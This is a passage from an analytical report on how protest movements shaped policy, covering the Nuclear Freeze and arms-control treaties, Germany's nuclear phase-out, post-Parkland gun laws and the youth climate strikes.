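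Congress was harder to win over. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze. A rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner also used the word "freeze", but applied it to equal and much lower numbers of weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union would have to negotiate cuts before anything stopped (Congressional Research Service, 1982). That August, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace its own freeze resolution with a substitute similar to Jackson and Warner's (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*).

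The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, after opponents had heavily amended it. According to Voteview's summary in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernizing and deploying nuclear weapons until Washington and Moscow had ratified an agreement. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* describes 42 hours of debate over a nonbinding text, and an amendment that would cancel any freeze if arms cuts did not follow within a reasonable time. The House Republican leader compared embracing the resolution to embracing "50 pounds of jello". Twenty days after passing it, the House voted 239 to 186 to fund the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). The Senate rejected the freeze that November.

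The White House had worked hard for this. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled telling officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each in the next thirty days. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the Freeze campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. Maar quotes a memo in which a White House aide instead recommended adopting "freeze language" to win over some of the movement's supporters. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles.

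The Democrats put the freeze in their platform in 1984, but Reagan won 49 states. Most voters supported a freeze, but too few chose a president on that basis to change the result. Press coverage had already fallen sharply, and in 1987 what remained of the Freeze campaign merged with SANE.

Downs would attribute the decline to discouragement and boredom. Meyer disagrees, arguing that antinuclear movements shrink when the government seems to be dealing with the problem, because people see less need to march. Reagan's softer language and the missile shield fit that account well. Maar also blames politicians who endorsed the freeze and then voted for new missiles, and the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September 1983. The steady polls suggest people had not changed their minds about a freeze, but Downs's theory concerns how much people think about a problem, which those polls did not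 measure.

The Freeze's demand reached the third rung, the political agenda, but went no further. The movement had more effect on weapons funding. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted, and McFarlane told Wittner that the administration needed a credible arms control policy to get even those. One part of the original demand, a halt to testing, became binding on the United States in 1992, when Congress passed a moratorium on American nuclear tests, with Hatfield again among its sponsors. This was 12 years after Forsberg's call and long after the mass protests had ended.

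### What brought the treaties about

Wittner, a historian and peace activist, gives the movement much of the credit for the treaties of 1963 and 1987. Other writers credit the leaders who made them, the crises that frightened those leaders, or American military strength.

The main rival explanation for the 1963 test ban is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The timing supports this explanation, since campaigners had demanded a test ban for five years without getting a treaty, and negotiators agreed on one nine months after the crisis. But the crisis does not explain why the leaders chose a test ban over some other agreement. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, notes that President Eisenhower had preferred other ideas, and that protest at home and abroad pushed a halt to testing to the top of the list. Diplomats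 had already been working on a test ban for years when Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to reduce the danger, so a solution was ready when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened.

Knopf generalizes from these cases that protest can force a government to negotiate and sometimes determines what the negotiations are about, but then has little influence on the terms. If the negotiators reach a deal, campaigners can help again by getting the Senate to ratify it, as Cousins did. Knopf's statistical analysis in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, though seeking talks falls far short of agreeing on a treaty.

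The argument is fiercer over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush said in 1992, and credited "peace through strength". Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* makes a more careful case for Reagan, arguing that he had long detested nuclear weapons and built up American forces partly to bargain them away later. Political trouble at home in 1986 and 1987, and pressures on the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, then gave him the chance. Leffler's *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) likewise stresses Reagan's sincere wish to negotiate, which reassured Gorbachev.

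Wittner's best evidence comes from Reagan's officials. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its medium-range missiles and the United States would not deploy new ones in Western Europe. Reagan later traced the idea to European nuclear politics, and an assistant secretary of state told a British campaigner that "we got the idea from your banners". Some officials backed the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to negotiate on these missiles separately from Reagan's planned missile shield, he told colleagues that he was responding to public opinion around the world. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought that backing out by then would have been "political dynamite".

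Meyer warns that officials' memoirs and interviews are a poor place to look for a movement's influence, because officials seldom credit protesters. That makes these admissions more persuasive, since the officials had little reason to flatter their opponents. But the admissions mostly explain why the United States made its offer and stuck to it, and they are weaker evidence of why the Soviet Union accepted.

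The strength argument is partly right here. European protesters wanted NATO to cancel its new missiles, and NATO began deploying them anyway in late 1983. If the protesters had succeeded, the Soviet Union would have had less to gain by scrapping its own. But military pressure alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union agreed to do so when it did. In *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, Knopf (2004) points out that Reagan faced four Soviet leaders and only Gorbachev responded this way, and that Soviet military spending never rose to match the American buildup. Knopf gives some credit to the buildup, some to the protests, and some to both leaders' flexibility.

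That division seems about right, but the European movements deserve more of the protesters' share of the credit than the American Freeze does, because the missiles were in Europe and Reagan announced the zero option before the Freeze had become a national force.

### What a halt on both sides requires

Forsberg's decision to call for a freeze by both superpowers made the Freeze popular, but it also meant that supporters could not achieve their demand on their own. Voters in nine states endorsed a freeze, but only the president could negotiate one, and he opposed it. Even a sympathetic president would have needed Soviet agreement.

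The United States and the Soviet Union would also have had to agree that they were roughly equal in nuclear strength. Forsberg assumed in her call that they were, so neither would lose by stopping, but Reagan said a freeze would lock the United States into inferiority. A halt favors whichever side is ahead, and rivals seldom agree on which side that is.

Under a freeze, each side would have needed a way to catch the other cheating. Each could count missile silos by satellite and detect most underground tests with seismometers. Production was harder to monitor, because satellites cannot show what workers are assembling inside a factory. A halt to AI training would raise a similar problem. Opponents of the freeze used the difficulty of verification effectively, and in California the actor Charlton Heston said in a television advertisement that nobody could verify a freeze.

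In 1986 a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which showed that Moscow would accept American monitors on its soil. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such contacts were sometimes crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. A mass march could not have done this work, which took a few skilled people with the right credentials.

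The INF Treaty went much further and let each side station inspectors at the other's missile plants. It also banned a whole class of missile, which made checking easier than under a limit. Inspectors didn't have to count every missile, because finding a single one would prove a violation. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in August 2019. The treaty had lasted 31 years, through several changes of government in both countries, so it counts as lasting regulation. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 after its only permitted extension. *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (Wittner, 2023) connects the collapse of arms control to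 the decline of popular pressure. That is plausible, but the treaties had survived for decades without large protests, and worsening relations between Washington and Moscow explain at least as much.

### From Wyhl to the last German reactor

The West German government could have closed nuclear power stations without a treaty, but in the 1970s all the main parties, the electricity companies and many unions supported nuclear power.

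In February 1975 builders began work on a reactor at Wyhl, a village near the French border. Local farmers and winegrowers occupied the site, partly because they feared that vapour from the cooling towers would harm the vines. Police cleared them two days later, but within the week about 28,000 people came to retake the site. Students from nearby Freiburg joined the protest, but the local people gave it credibility. The occupation lasted most of the year. A court halted construction in 1977, and the plant was never built.

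Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) helps explain why success at one site did not become national policy. It compares anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany by how open each political system was to outsiders' demands and how effectively each government could carry out its decisions. Sweden was open and effective, so the movement worked through parties and a referendum, and policy changed fairly soon. The United States was open but weak at carrying out policy. Opponents used hearings and lawsuits to delay reactors and raise their cost, but did not get a national ban. France was closed and effective, and built its reactors despite large protests. West Germany was closed but weak, which led to site occupations, court cases and a long stalemate.

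Each combination has only one country, so any other difference between the four could have produced the same results. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and found that public opinion, conflict within the elite and the viability of the movement's goal mattered, along with institutions. Which political opportunities mattered depended on what the movement was asking for.

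After the existing parties shut them out, West German activists helped found the Greens in 1980. The party drew heavily on people under 35 and entered the national parliament in 1983 with 5.6% of the vote. Helping to build it was probably young people's largest contribution, but it took a long time to change policy. The Greens first joined a national government in 1998, and the law they wanted passed in 2002, 27 years after the protests at Wyhl. It banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce before it had to close.

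In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Three months later, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within weeks, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, to lead a state government for the first time. That summer Merkel's coalition reversed itself, closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine. The last three shut on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies.

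Fukushima closely fits Birkland's account of focusing events. Everyone could see the damage, and Germany had a party and a network of local groups ready to use it. France and the United States kept their reactors running after the same accident. The accident explains the timing of Germany's decision, but it would probably have had much less effect there without the decades of organizing that preceded it.

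The German closure has also proved hard to undo, for a reason consistent with Patashnik's work. The government settled with the electricity companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion, and the companies began dismantling the plants. Critics say that the exit kept coal plants open longer than necessary, and Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called it a mistake, but a new government cannot restart reactors that have been dismantled.

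Countries that kept their reactors running found it easier to reverse a decision to close them. Sweden's parliament decided in 1980 to close all the country's reactors by 2010 but later abandoned the plan, and the government now wants new reactors. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025, when some of its reactors were still running.

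## Gun control after Parkland: fast state laws and a slow federal response

Teenagers who had survived the Parkland school shooting helped push a gun law through the Florida legislature in 23 days. Gun laws are easier to reverse than the dismantling of a reactor, because a later legislature can repeal them or a court can strike them down, but most of the law Florida passed in March 2018 is still in force, even though Republicans have governed the state throughout. Congress took more than four years to pass a significant gun law, and did so only after two more massacres.

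### Three weeks in Tallahassee

On 14 February 2018, a 19-year-old former student killed 14 students and three staff members at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, with a rifle he had bought legally. Within days, some survivors were giving speeches and interviews. The next week, about a hundred of them rode buses to Tallahassee, the state capital, to meet legislators. While they were travelling, the Florida House voted 71 to 36 against debating a ban on assault weapons, which are roughly semi-automatic rifles with military features. Many of the students wanted that ban most, and Florida still does not have one.

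They did get a law, though, a $400 million package that legislators rushed through in the last days of their annual session (Los Angeles Times, 2018). It raised the minimum age for buying a gun from 18 to 21, which mattered mainly for rifles and shotguns, because federal law already barred dealers from selling handguns to anyone under 21. It also extended Florida's three-day waiting period from handguns to most other guns and banned bump stocks, which make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. A "red flag" provision let police ask a judge for an order to take guns from someone who seemed dangerous. The package also paid for mental health services and for a programme to train and arm school employees who volunteered.

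The Senate passed the bill by 20 to 18 and the House by 67 to 50, with 57 House Republicans and ten Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans and 31 Democrats against. Many of the Democrats favoured stricter gun laws but would not vote to arm school staff. Some Black legislators feared that armed staff would endanger Black pupils, and Health News Florida's *School Safety Bill Passes After Emotional Debate* described "bipartisan and racial divisions". The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, had lobbied against the bill, according to Education Week (2023). Governor Rick Scott, a Republican, signed it on 9 March, and the NRA sued the same day.

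The largest protests came too late to influence any of this. Students across the country walked out of class on 14 March, and the Parkland students' demonstration in Washington, March for Our Lives, followed on 24 March. Before voting, Florida's legislators had seen a rally at the Capitol, survivors in their offices and two bereaved fathers in the gallery. Relatives of all 17 victims had also written to demand that they pass the bill, according to Education Week (2018).

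The bill's sponsor said meetings with survivors and families had "significantly influenced" it, according to a press release reproduced in Florida Trend's *Florida Senate passes Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Act*. Politicians have a reason to say this, since yielding to grieving parents looks better than worrying about an election, and Scott was about to run for the US Senate. The survivors' influence also had limits. Good Morning America (2018) reported that about 20 protesters lay down in the Capitol rotunda on 6 March to demand an assault weapons ban, but the House passed the bill without one the next day.

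### Most of the marchers were adults

Nobody knows how many people joined the march in Washington. The Washington Times (2018) reported estimates of 200,000 from researchers and more than 850,000 from the organizers. A legislator judging the strength of public feeling by turnout would have had to choose between numbers that differ by a factor of four.

The evidence on who came is better. The sociologist Dana Fisher, then at the University of Maryland, led a team that approached every fifth person at set points in the crowd. Fisher reported the results from 256 marchers in Good Authority. Only about 10% were under 18, and the adults' average age was just under 49. Given the sample size, the true share of minors was probably between 6% and 13%.

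Fisher's article gives no figure for people under 30, but they were very unlikely to have been a majority. If half the crowd had been under 30, and those aged 18 to 29 had averaged 24, the rest of the adults would have had to average nearly 70. So March for Our Lives was youth-led, but most of the people at its largest event were not young. In the AI walkout of October 2026, by contrast, adults led a mostly young crowd. The smaller marches in other cities may have drawn more teenagers, who could attend without paying for a trip to Washington, but Fisher's team did not survey those marches.

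The survey also suggests that many marchers came for reasons other than guns. About 27% had never protested before, and 12% of these newcomers named gun control as a reason for coming, compared with 60% of the experienced protesters. More of the newcomers mentioned peace or President Trump. Some may also have come for the free concert, which included Ariana Grande and Lin-Manuel Miranda. In the whole sample, 89% had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016, so a Republican senator reasoning as in Lohmann's model could have discounted most of the crowd. But 16% called themselves moderates, a larger share than at any other large Washington protest that Fisher's team had surveyed since Trump took office.

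### About half the states act

The gun control group Giffords (2018) counted 67 new laws that year, across 26 states and the District of Columbia, intended to keep guns from dangerous people or otherwise reduce gun violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Year-end report shows increase in gun control legislation* (2018) counted 75 separate measures in these laws, up from 22 in 2017.

An advocacy group decides for itself what belongs in such a count, and a minor change to court procedure counts as much as a new age limit. But the rise was real, as The New York Times' *After Parkland, a New Surge in State Gun Control Laws* (2018) reported that the NRA's own data showed a similar trend. States had passed hundreds of gun laws in the years after an earlier shooting, in which a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Most of those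 laws made guns easier to get, according to RealClearEducation's *The Year the Gun Conversation Changed* (2018). In 2018, legislatures passed far fewer laws of that kind.

The following year, states passed another 70 gun control laws. Giffords (2019) put the total since Parkland at 137, in 32 states and the District of Columbia. About 17 of the 23 states that passed laws in the second year had also done so in 2018, and 18 states passed none in either year.

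Some states acted repeatedly while others did not act. As a rough test, this pattern fits Amenta's theory, which stresses sympathetic officials, better than Lohmann's. The political scientist Robert Spitzer gave a similar explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *States expected to carry momentum forward for stricter gun laws*, noting that Democrats controlled more state legislatures by then.

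Florida does not fit this pattern, because its legislature was strongly Republican. Vermont is a partial exception, since its Republican governor, Phil Scott, had opposed new gun laws. He changed his mind in February 2018, when Vermont police arrested a teenager over a plan to attack a school. Florida had just had a school shooting, and Vermont had come near to one. Unsympathetic officials in other states mostly did nothing, though they saw the same marches on television.

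### Congress waits for another shooting

Congress's first response to Parkland was small. In March 2018 it used a spending bill to fund school security and give agencies incentives to report more records to the background check system. The next year, the new Democratic majority in the House passed a bill to require background checks on nearly all gun sales, but the Senate never voted on it.

In May 2022 an 18-year-old killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later, another 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. A small group of senators from both parties began negotiating almost immediately. The Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 to 33 and the House by 234 to 193, and President Biden signed it on 25 June, 32 days after Uvalde.

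The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 was the first major federal gun control law in almost 30 years, but a cautious one. The gunmen in Buffalo and Uvalde had both bought their rifles legally at 18, and the act did not raise the minimum age. Instead it allowed more time for background checks on buyers under 21 and required a search for juvenile records. It also made gun trafficking a federal crime, along with buying a gun for someone barred from having one. It banned more people convicted of domestic violence from owning guns, offered states money that they could spend on red flag programmes, and funded a large expansion of mental health services.

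March for Our Lives held a second national day of marches on 11 June, a day before the senators announced the outline of a deal. It was much smaller than the first and came when the talks were well under way. The campaign had helped keep attention on the issue since 2018, but the two shootings probably did at least as much to bring about the act. The timing is close to what Downs's theory implies, since states passed laws within two years of the peak in attention and Congress did not act until after another peak.

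Grief after a mass shooting is not enough on its own to get a bill through Congress. After Sandy Hook, parents of the murdered children lobbied senators in person in Washington, and about 90% of Americans said in polls that they supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013, a bill to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and online failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

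The 2022 act got eleven more votes than that, partly because it was narrower and did not extend background checks to private sales. The politics had also changed. The NRA had spent three years on internal feuds and a failed attempt at bankruptcy, and only two of the 15 Republican senators who voted for the act were up for re-election that year. No one can say how much each factor mattered, but none depended on a larger march.

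### Eight years of attempts to undo it

The Florida House voted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to let 18-year-olds buy rifles and shotguns again, but the state Senate let the bill die each time. The NRA challenged the age limit in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2023, and the full court did so again in March 2025.

James Uthmeier, whom Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed as attorney general, then announced that Florida would no longer defend the age limit if the NRA appealed, according to Florida Politics' *James Uthmeier says AG office will stand down*. That August, Uthmeier's office asked the US Supreme Court to take the case and find the law unconstitutional (WUSF, 2025). Brady, a gun control group that dates from the 1970s, filed a brief on the other side, with a lead lawyer from Covington & Burling, a large Washington law firm (Brady Center, 2025).

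The Supreme Court turned away the NRA's appeal on 30 June 2026 (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court turns away cases testing firearm age restrictions*), so the age limit stands. It has survived three repeal votes in the House, an eight-year court challenge and the state's refusal to defend it, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder of outcomes. The red flag provision has reached at least the fifth rung, because Florida judges have issued thousands of orders under it.

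The waiting period is at greater risk. The NRA and others challenged it in August 2025, and in June 2026 Uthmeier proposed a settlement in which the state would agree that it was unconstitutional and stop enforcing it. WUSF's *Florida's gun waiting period could end as state AG sides with challengers* (2026) reports that this would end both the 2018 rule for rifles and shotguns and the older one for handguns, which 84% of Florida's voters approved in 1990. It also quotes a RAND Corporation researcher who called the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and homicides "moderately good". By November the judge had still not approved the settlement. In *NRA, State of Florida Agree Waiting Periods Unconstitutional*, Knighton (2026), who writes for a gun-rights site, is annoyed by the delay.

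Opponents of the waiting period had always lacked the votes to repeal it, but with a sympathetic attorney general they may not need to. Although Patashnik's account of lock-in mostly concerns legislatures, a law that restricts what people may buy can lose its protection when one official is replaced. Uthmeier had also just refused to defend an older Florida law that barred people under 21 from carrying concealed guns. The elected prosecutor for Broward County, which includes Parkland, volunteered to defend it (Florida Bulldog, 2026), but a state appeals court struck it down.

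More challenges are coming. In September 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal age limit for buying handguns is unconstitutional. Gun-rights advocates hope the opinion will weaken Florida's limit too (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier embraces DOJ opinion finding federal handgun sales ban unconstitutional*). At the end of November the Supreme Court was about to hear a case on states' power over semi-automatic weapons (Totenberg and Arcuri, 2026, *The Supreme Court case that could change America's gun laws*).

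The federal gains that depended on a president's decision were the first to be reversed. Biden set up a White House Office of Gun Violence Prevention in September 2023. Maxwell Frost, a former March for Our Lives organizer who had won a seat in Congress at 25, was one of its main advocates. He had introduced a bill to establish the office by law, but Congress did not pass it, and the Trump administration closed the office in January 2025. The 2022 act has proved harder to remove because Congress would have to repeal it, but parts of it are still vulnerable. In 2025 the Education Department moved to cancel about $1 billion in school mental health grants that the act had funded, and the requirement to look for young buyers' juvenile records expires in 2032 unless Congress renews it.

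March for Our Lives has shrunk. Its political arm took in $10.9 million in 2022–23, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank. In March 2025 the group announced that it was laying off most of its full-time staff. Its new director, Jaclyn Corin, a co-founder who was 17 at the time of the shooting, spoke of "financial challenges". March For Our Lives (2025) presented the change as a return to the group's roots.

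McAdam's work on turnover suggests that the group would decline when its founders left college, in about 2022 or 2023. Instead, it had a good fundraising year then, possibly because of the Uvalde shooting, and got into difficulty a year or two later. By that time it had employees, so a fall in donations threatened it more than graduation did. Some of the people it trained have stayed in politics, including Frost and the co-founder David Hogg, who became a vice chair of the Democratic National Committee in early 2025.

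### Why Florida acted

The most useful comparison is the June 2016 shooting at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando, Florida, where a gunman killed 49 people. Scott was already governor and Republicans already controlled both chambers, but the high death toll and public grief were not enough to get new state gun restrictions passed that year or the next.

One difference was the calendar. The legislature had adjourned in March 2016, and Republican leaders refused the Democrats' request for a special session. The Parkland shooting happened with more than three weeks of the session left. If it had happened in late March, legislators could have waited almost a year to act, and most reporters would have left by then. The calendar cannot explain Congress's slow response, because Congress meets for most of the year and could have acted after any of these shootings.

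The Parkland survivors also differed from the people who spoke out after Pulse. They were articulate, numerous and free to spend weeks on the campaign, and they were the children whom the state had failed to protect at school. Legislators would have found it hard to treat them as just another interest group. Survivors and grieving families spoke out after Pulse too, but many of the victims there were gay and Latino, and some Republican legislators may have felt less pressure to respond. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the result was due to the students and how much to the legislative session.

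The law drew heavily on earlier work. Five states had red flag laws before Parkland, so Florida could copy a policy that police and judges were already using. Seven other states also adopted one in 2018. The waiting period and the age limit extended rules that already applied to handguns. As Kingdon's theory would predict, when the window opened, legislators chose measures that were ready and that their party could tolerate. They did not adopt the students' main demand, a ban on assault weapons, although several other states had bans they could have copied.

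Older organizations had done much of the preparation. The gun control movement had emerged larger from the failure in Congress after Sandy Hook, and it now included Moms Demand Action, which a mother in Indiana started the day after that shooting. By 2018, national groups had lawyers, model bills and volunteers in every state. The students brought these groups more attention than they had gotten on their own, and celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey and George Clooney helped pay for the march. Without the older groups, Florida would probably still have passed a law because the pressure there was so direct, but it is hard to see how 25 other states would have passed theirs.

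An opponent that can fund years of litigation can still win after the public stops paying attention. The NRA lost in the Florida legislature but later did better in the courts. In June 2022, on the same day the Senate passed the federal act, the Supreme Court ruled in an NRA-backed case that gun restrictions must fit the country's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". Most of the later challenges to state gun laws rely on that ruling.

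The Million Mom March had much the same problem in 2000. On Mother's Day, a year after the Columbine school shooting, a crowd that organizers put at 750,000 gathered in Washington to demand that the government license handgun owners and register their guns. By Fisher's account, the average marcher was about as old as the adults at March for Our Lives. Congress passed nothing, and in 2004 it let the federal ban on assault weapons expire. The organization behind the march could not support itself for long, and in 2001 it merged into Brady, the group that defended Florida's age limit in the Supreme Court in 2025.

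## The youth climate movement: strikes, laws, lawsuits and reversals

Young people started the school climate strikes, ran them for years, and drew crowds in far more countries than the American marches against guns did. Within four years of the first strike, the European Union, Germany and the United States all had major new climate laws. By late 2026, Europe had kept its main targets but loosened some of the rules for meeting them, and Congress had undone much of the American law.

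### From one pupil to 7.6 million

On 20 August 2018, three weeks before Sweden's election, 15-year-old Greta Thunberg skipped school and sat down outside the Swedish parliament. After the election she kept striking every Friday, and pupils in other countries copied the idea under the name Fridays for Future. Organizers estimated that more than a million people joined the first coordinated global strike on 15 March 2019.

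The strikes peaked between 20 and 27 September 2019, during a United Nations climate summit in New York. The campaign group 350.org put the week's turnout at 7.6 million in its press release *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019). This is also an organizers' figure, and anyone who marched on both Fridays could have been counted twice. Independent estimates varied a lot even for a single march. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, puts the Berlin crowd between 100,000 and 270,000.

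Their team approached more than 13,000 marchers in 19 cities that week, using fixed rules to decide whom to pick, and about a quarter replied. Teenagers aged 14 to 19 made up 31% of the marchers, down from 45% in March, and the median age had risen from 21 to 28, partly because the organizers had asked adults to join. A median of 28 means that slightly more than half of those who replied were under 30, so young people led the September strikes and also narrowly made up most of the marchers. Ages varied widely by city. In Warsaw most of the marchers were teenagers, while in New York, Stockholm, Sydney and Brussels almost half were 46 or older. The real crowds were probably somewhat younger than the survey suggests, because in most countries the researchers could not question children under 15 without a parent's permission.

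Most marchers said climate change made them worried, frustrated and angry, but only about a third felt hopeless. Among those aged 25 or under, 54% were hopeful that policies could deal with the problem, compared with 38% of older marchers. In the cities the researchers surveyed twice, this hope had generally fallen since March.

Only 9% of the younger marchers came alone, but just 36% said that someone had personally asked them to come, and 45% had learned of the march mainly through social media. Friends mattered, but they did less of the recruiting than McAdam's work on Freedom Summer would suggest. Online posts may be enough to fill a single march, though keeping a local group going for months is harder.

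The strikes also became easier to join. A pupil who skipped school alone in 2018 risked punishment. For the strike of 20 September 2019, New York City excused its 1.1 million pupils in advance if their parents agreed. This made the crowd bigger but, by Lohmann's reasoning, made attendance a weaker signal of commitment.

### Turnout fell much further than concern

Turnout in Germany was falling before the pandemic, which is usually blamed for the movement's decline. Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Five years of Fridays for Future* that school strikes at first seemed subversive, then became ordinary and stopped being news. Covid then ended the weekly demonstrations, and the movement never revived them. Last Generation, a more radical group that blocked roads with a handful of people at a time, took over many of the headlines.

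The best comparison of turnout is between two strikes in Berlin, each held shortly before a national election. About 20,000 people marched in 2021, but only 2,000 to 3,000 in February 2025, according to *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* (Ribbeck, 2025). The movement still brought out tens of thousands of people in about 70 places across Germany on 13 November 2026 (Deutschlandfunk, 2026, *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik"*). Organizers had counted 1.4 million in the country on a single day in September 2019. The 2026 strike drew 3,000 people in Hamburg, where organizers wanted them to form letters spelling out that Chancellor Merz had a responsibility (Böhm, 2026, *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*).

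Germans' concern about the environment and climate declined much less than protest attendance, which fell by at least 85% in Berlin. Goethe-Institut's *The German Environmental Movement in Transition* cites government surveys in which the share who considered environmental and climate protection very important fell from 65% in 2020 to 54% a few years later.

Downs's third stage, when people learn what a solution would cost, fits part of this. Ribbeck links the parties' silence on climate in 2025 to a bitter dispute over the cost of replacing gas and oil heating. But the war in Ukraine and inflation would have pushed climate down the agenda even without that dispute. Many of the original strikers had also left school. In 2024 the German movement sought new allies by backing a strike by public transport workers. DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024) presented this change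 as an attempt to stop the decline.

### Brussels had a plan ready

Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, announced the European Green Deal in December 2019, less than three months after the largest strikes. It was a programme to cut the EU's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050 and to change energy, transport and farming accordingly. The Commission had already proposed the 2050 goal in November 2018, when the school strikes had barely spread beyond Sweden, so the timing alone does not show that the Deal was a response to the strikes.

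The strikes probably did more to make the goal urgent. In the European elections of May 2019, the Greens and their allies grew from about 50 seats to 74. That July the Parliament confirmed von der Leyen with only nine votes to spare, after she had promised a climate law within her first 100 days. The Greens voted against her anyway, but she also needed Social Democrats and Liberals who wanted more done on climate. This fits Kingdon's account well, since officials had a proposal and the protests and the election gave politicians a reason to adopt it. The studies of protest and voting bear on how many votes the strikes moved.

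The European Climate Law of 2021 made the 2050 goal binding and raised the 2030 target from a 40% to a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels. The Parliament had wanted 60%. Thunberg had called the Commission's first draft "surrender", because a distant target would let governments keep polluting in the meantime. She wanted a carbon budget, a fixed limit on total emissions that would apply from the start.

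The EU first weakened the rules that affect people soonest. In late 2025, EU governments and the Parliament agreed to postpone a carbon price on heating and road fuel by a year, to 2028. In the same deal, they set a new target of cutting emissions 90% by 2040, but countries may meet up to five percentage points of it by paying for reductions outside Europe. The Commission then proposed letting carmakers keep selling some petrol and diesel cars after 2035. None of this changed the targets for 2030 and 2050.

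### Germany's law, and the court that sharpened it

On 20 September 2019, while climate strikers marched, Angela Merkel's coalition agreed on a climate package. The strikers thought it was feeble. They had asked for a carbon price that would quickly reach €180 a tonne, but the package started at €10. In December the state governments, several of which included Greens, got the starting price raised to €25.

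Germany's coalition parties had promised a climate law in March 2018, before Thunberg's first strike, and the environment ministry had a draft by February 2019. Merkel's party resisted it for months. Then the Greens doubled their vote in the European election, and by June some polls had them ahead of Merkel's party. The strikers made the existing bill much harder to delay and perhaps a little harder to weaken.

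The Climate Action Act, passed that autumn, set yearly emissions limits until 2030 for each sector of the economy, such as transport or buildings. When a sector exceeded its limit, the responsible minister had three months to propose a remedy. This was an unusually strong mechanism because it required a specific person to act quickly.

Young people won their clearest legal victory over the act's lack of an adequate plan for the years after 2030. A group that included Luisa Neubauer, Germany's best-known striker, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, with support from Greenpeace and other established organizations. In April 2021 the court announced that part of the act was unconstitutional. It rejected the claim that the state was already failing in its duty to protect people from climate change. But the judges reasoned that if Germany used up most of its remaining carbon budget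 by 2030, it would then need cuts so drastic that they would restrict almost every freedom of people who were young at the time of the ruling.

The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out a path beyond 2030. The government proposed amendments within two weeks, bringing the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045 and raising the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, which the court had not asked for. An election was five months away, and the Greens were again near the top of the polls. The ruling had its full effect only because politicians had their own reasons to go further.

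Three years later a coalition that included the Greens dismantled the yearly sector limits. Transport had repeatedly exceeded its limit, and the transport minister had warned that obeying the act might mean banning driving at weekends. Under the 2024 amendment, the government adds all the sectors together and has to act only if forecasts in two successive years show that it will miss the overall target. Merz's government has kept the target of neutrality by 2045. In March 2025, when few people were attending climate protests, Merz needed the Greens' votes to create a €500 billion investment fund. The Greens used that bargaining power to get the 2045 target written into the constitution as one of the fund's purposes.

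### Sunrise, the Green New Deal and a law made of money

American students launched the Sunrise Movement in April 2017. According to Ballotpedia's *Sunrise Movement*, it became nationally known in November 2018, when its members occupied the office of House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in Congress, visited them. About 200 people took part, and police arrested 51.

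They were demanding a Green New Deal, which would move the country to clean energy within about ten years and guarantee jobs to those who needed them. Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced it as a nonbinding resolution in February 2019. The Senate's Republican leader called an early vote to embarrass the Democrats. Most of them voted "present", and the resolution failed with 57 votes against and none in favor.

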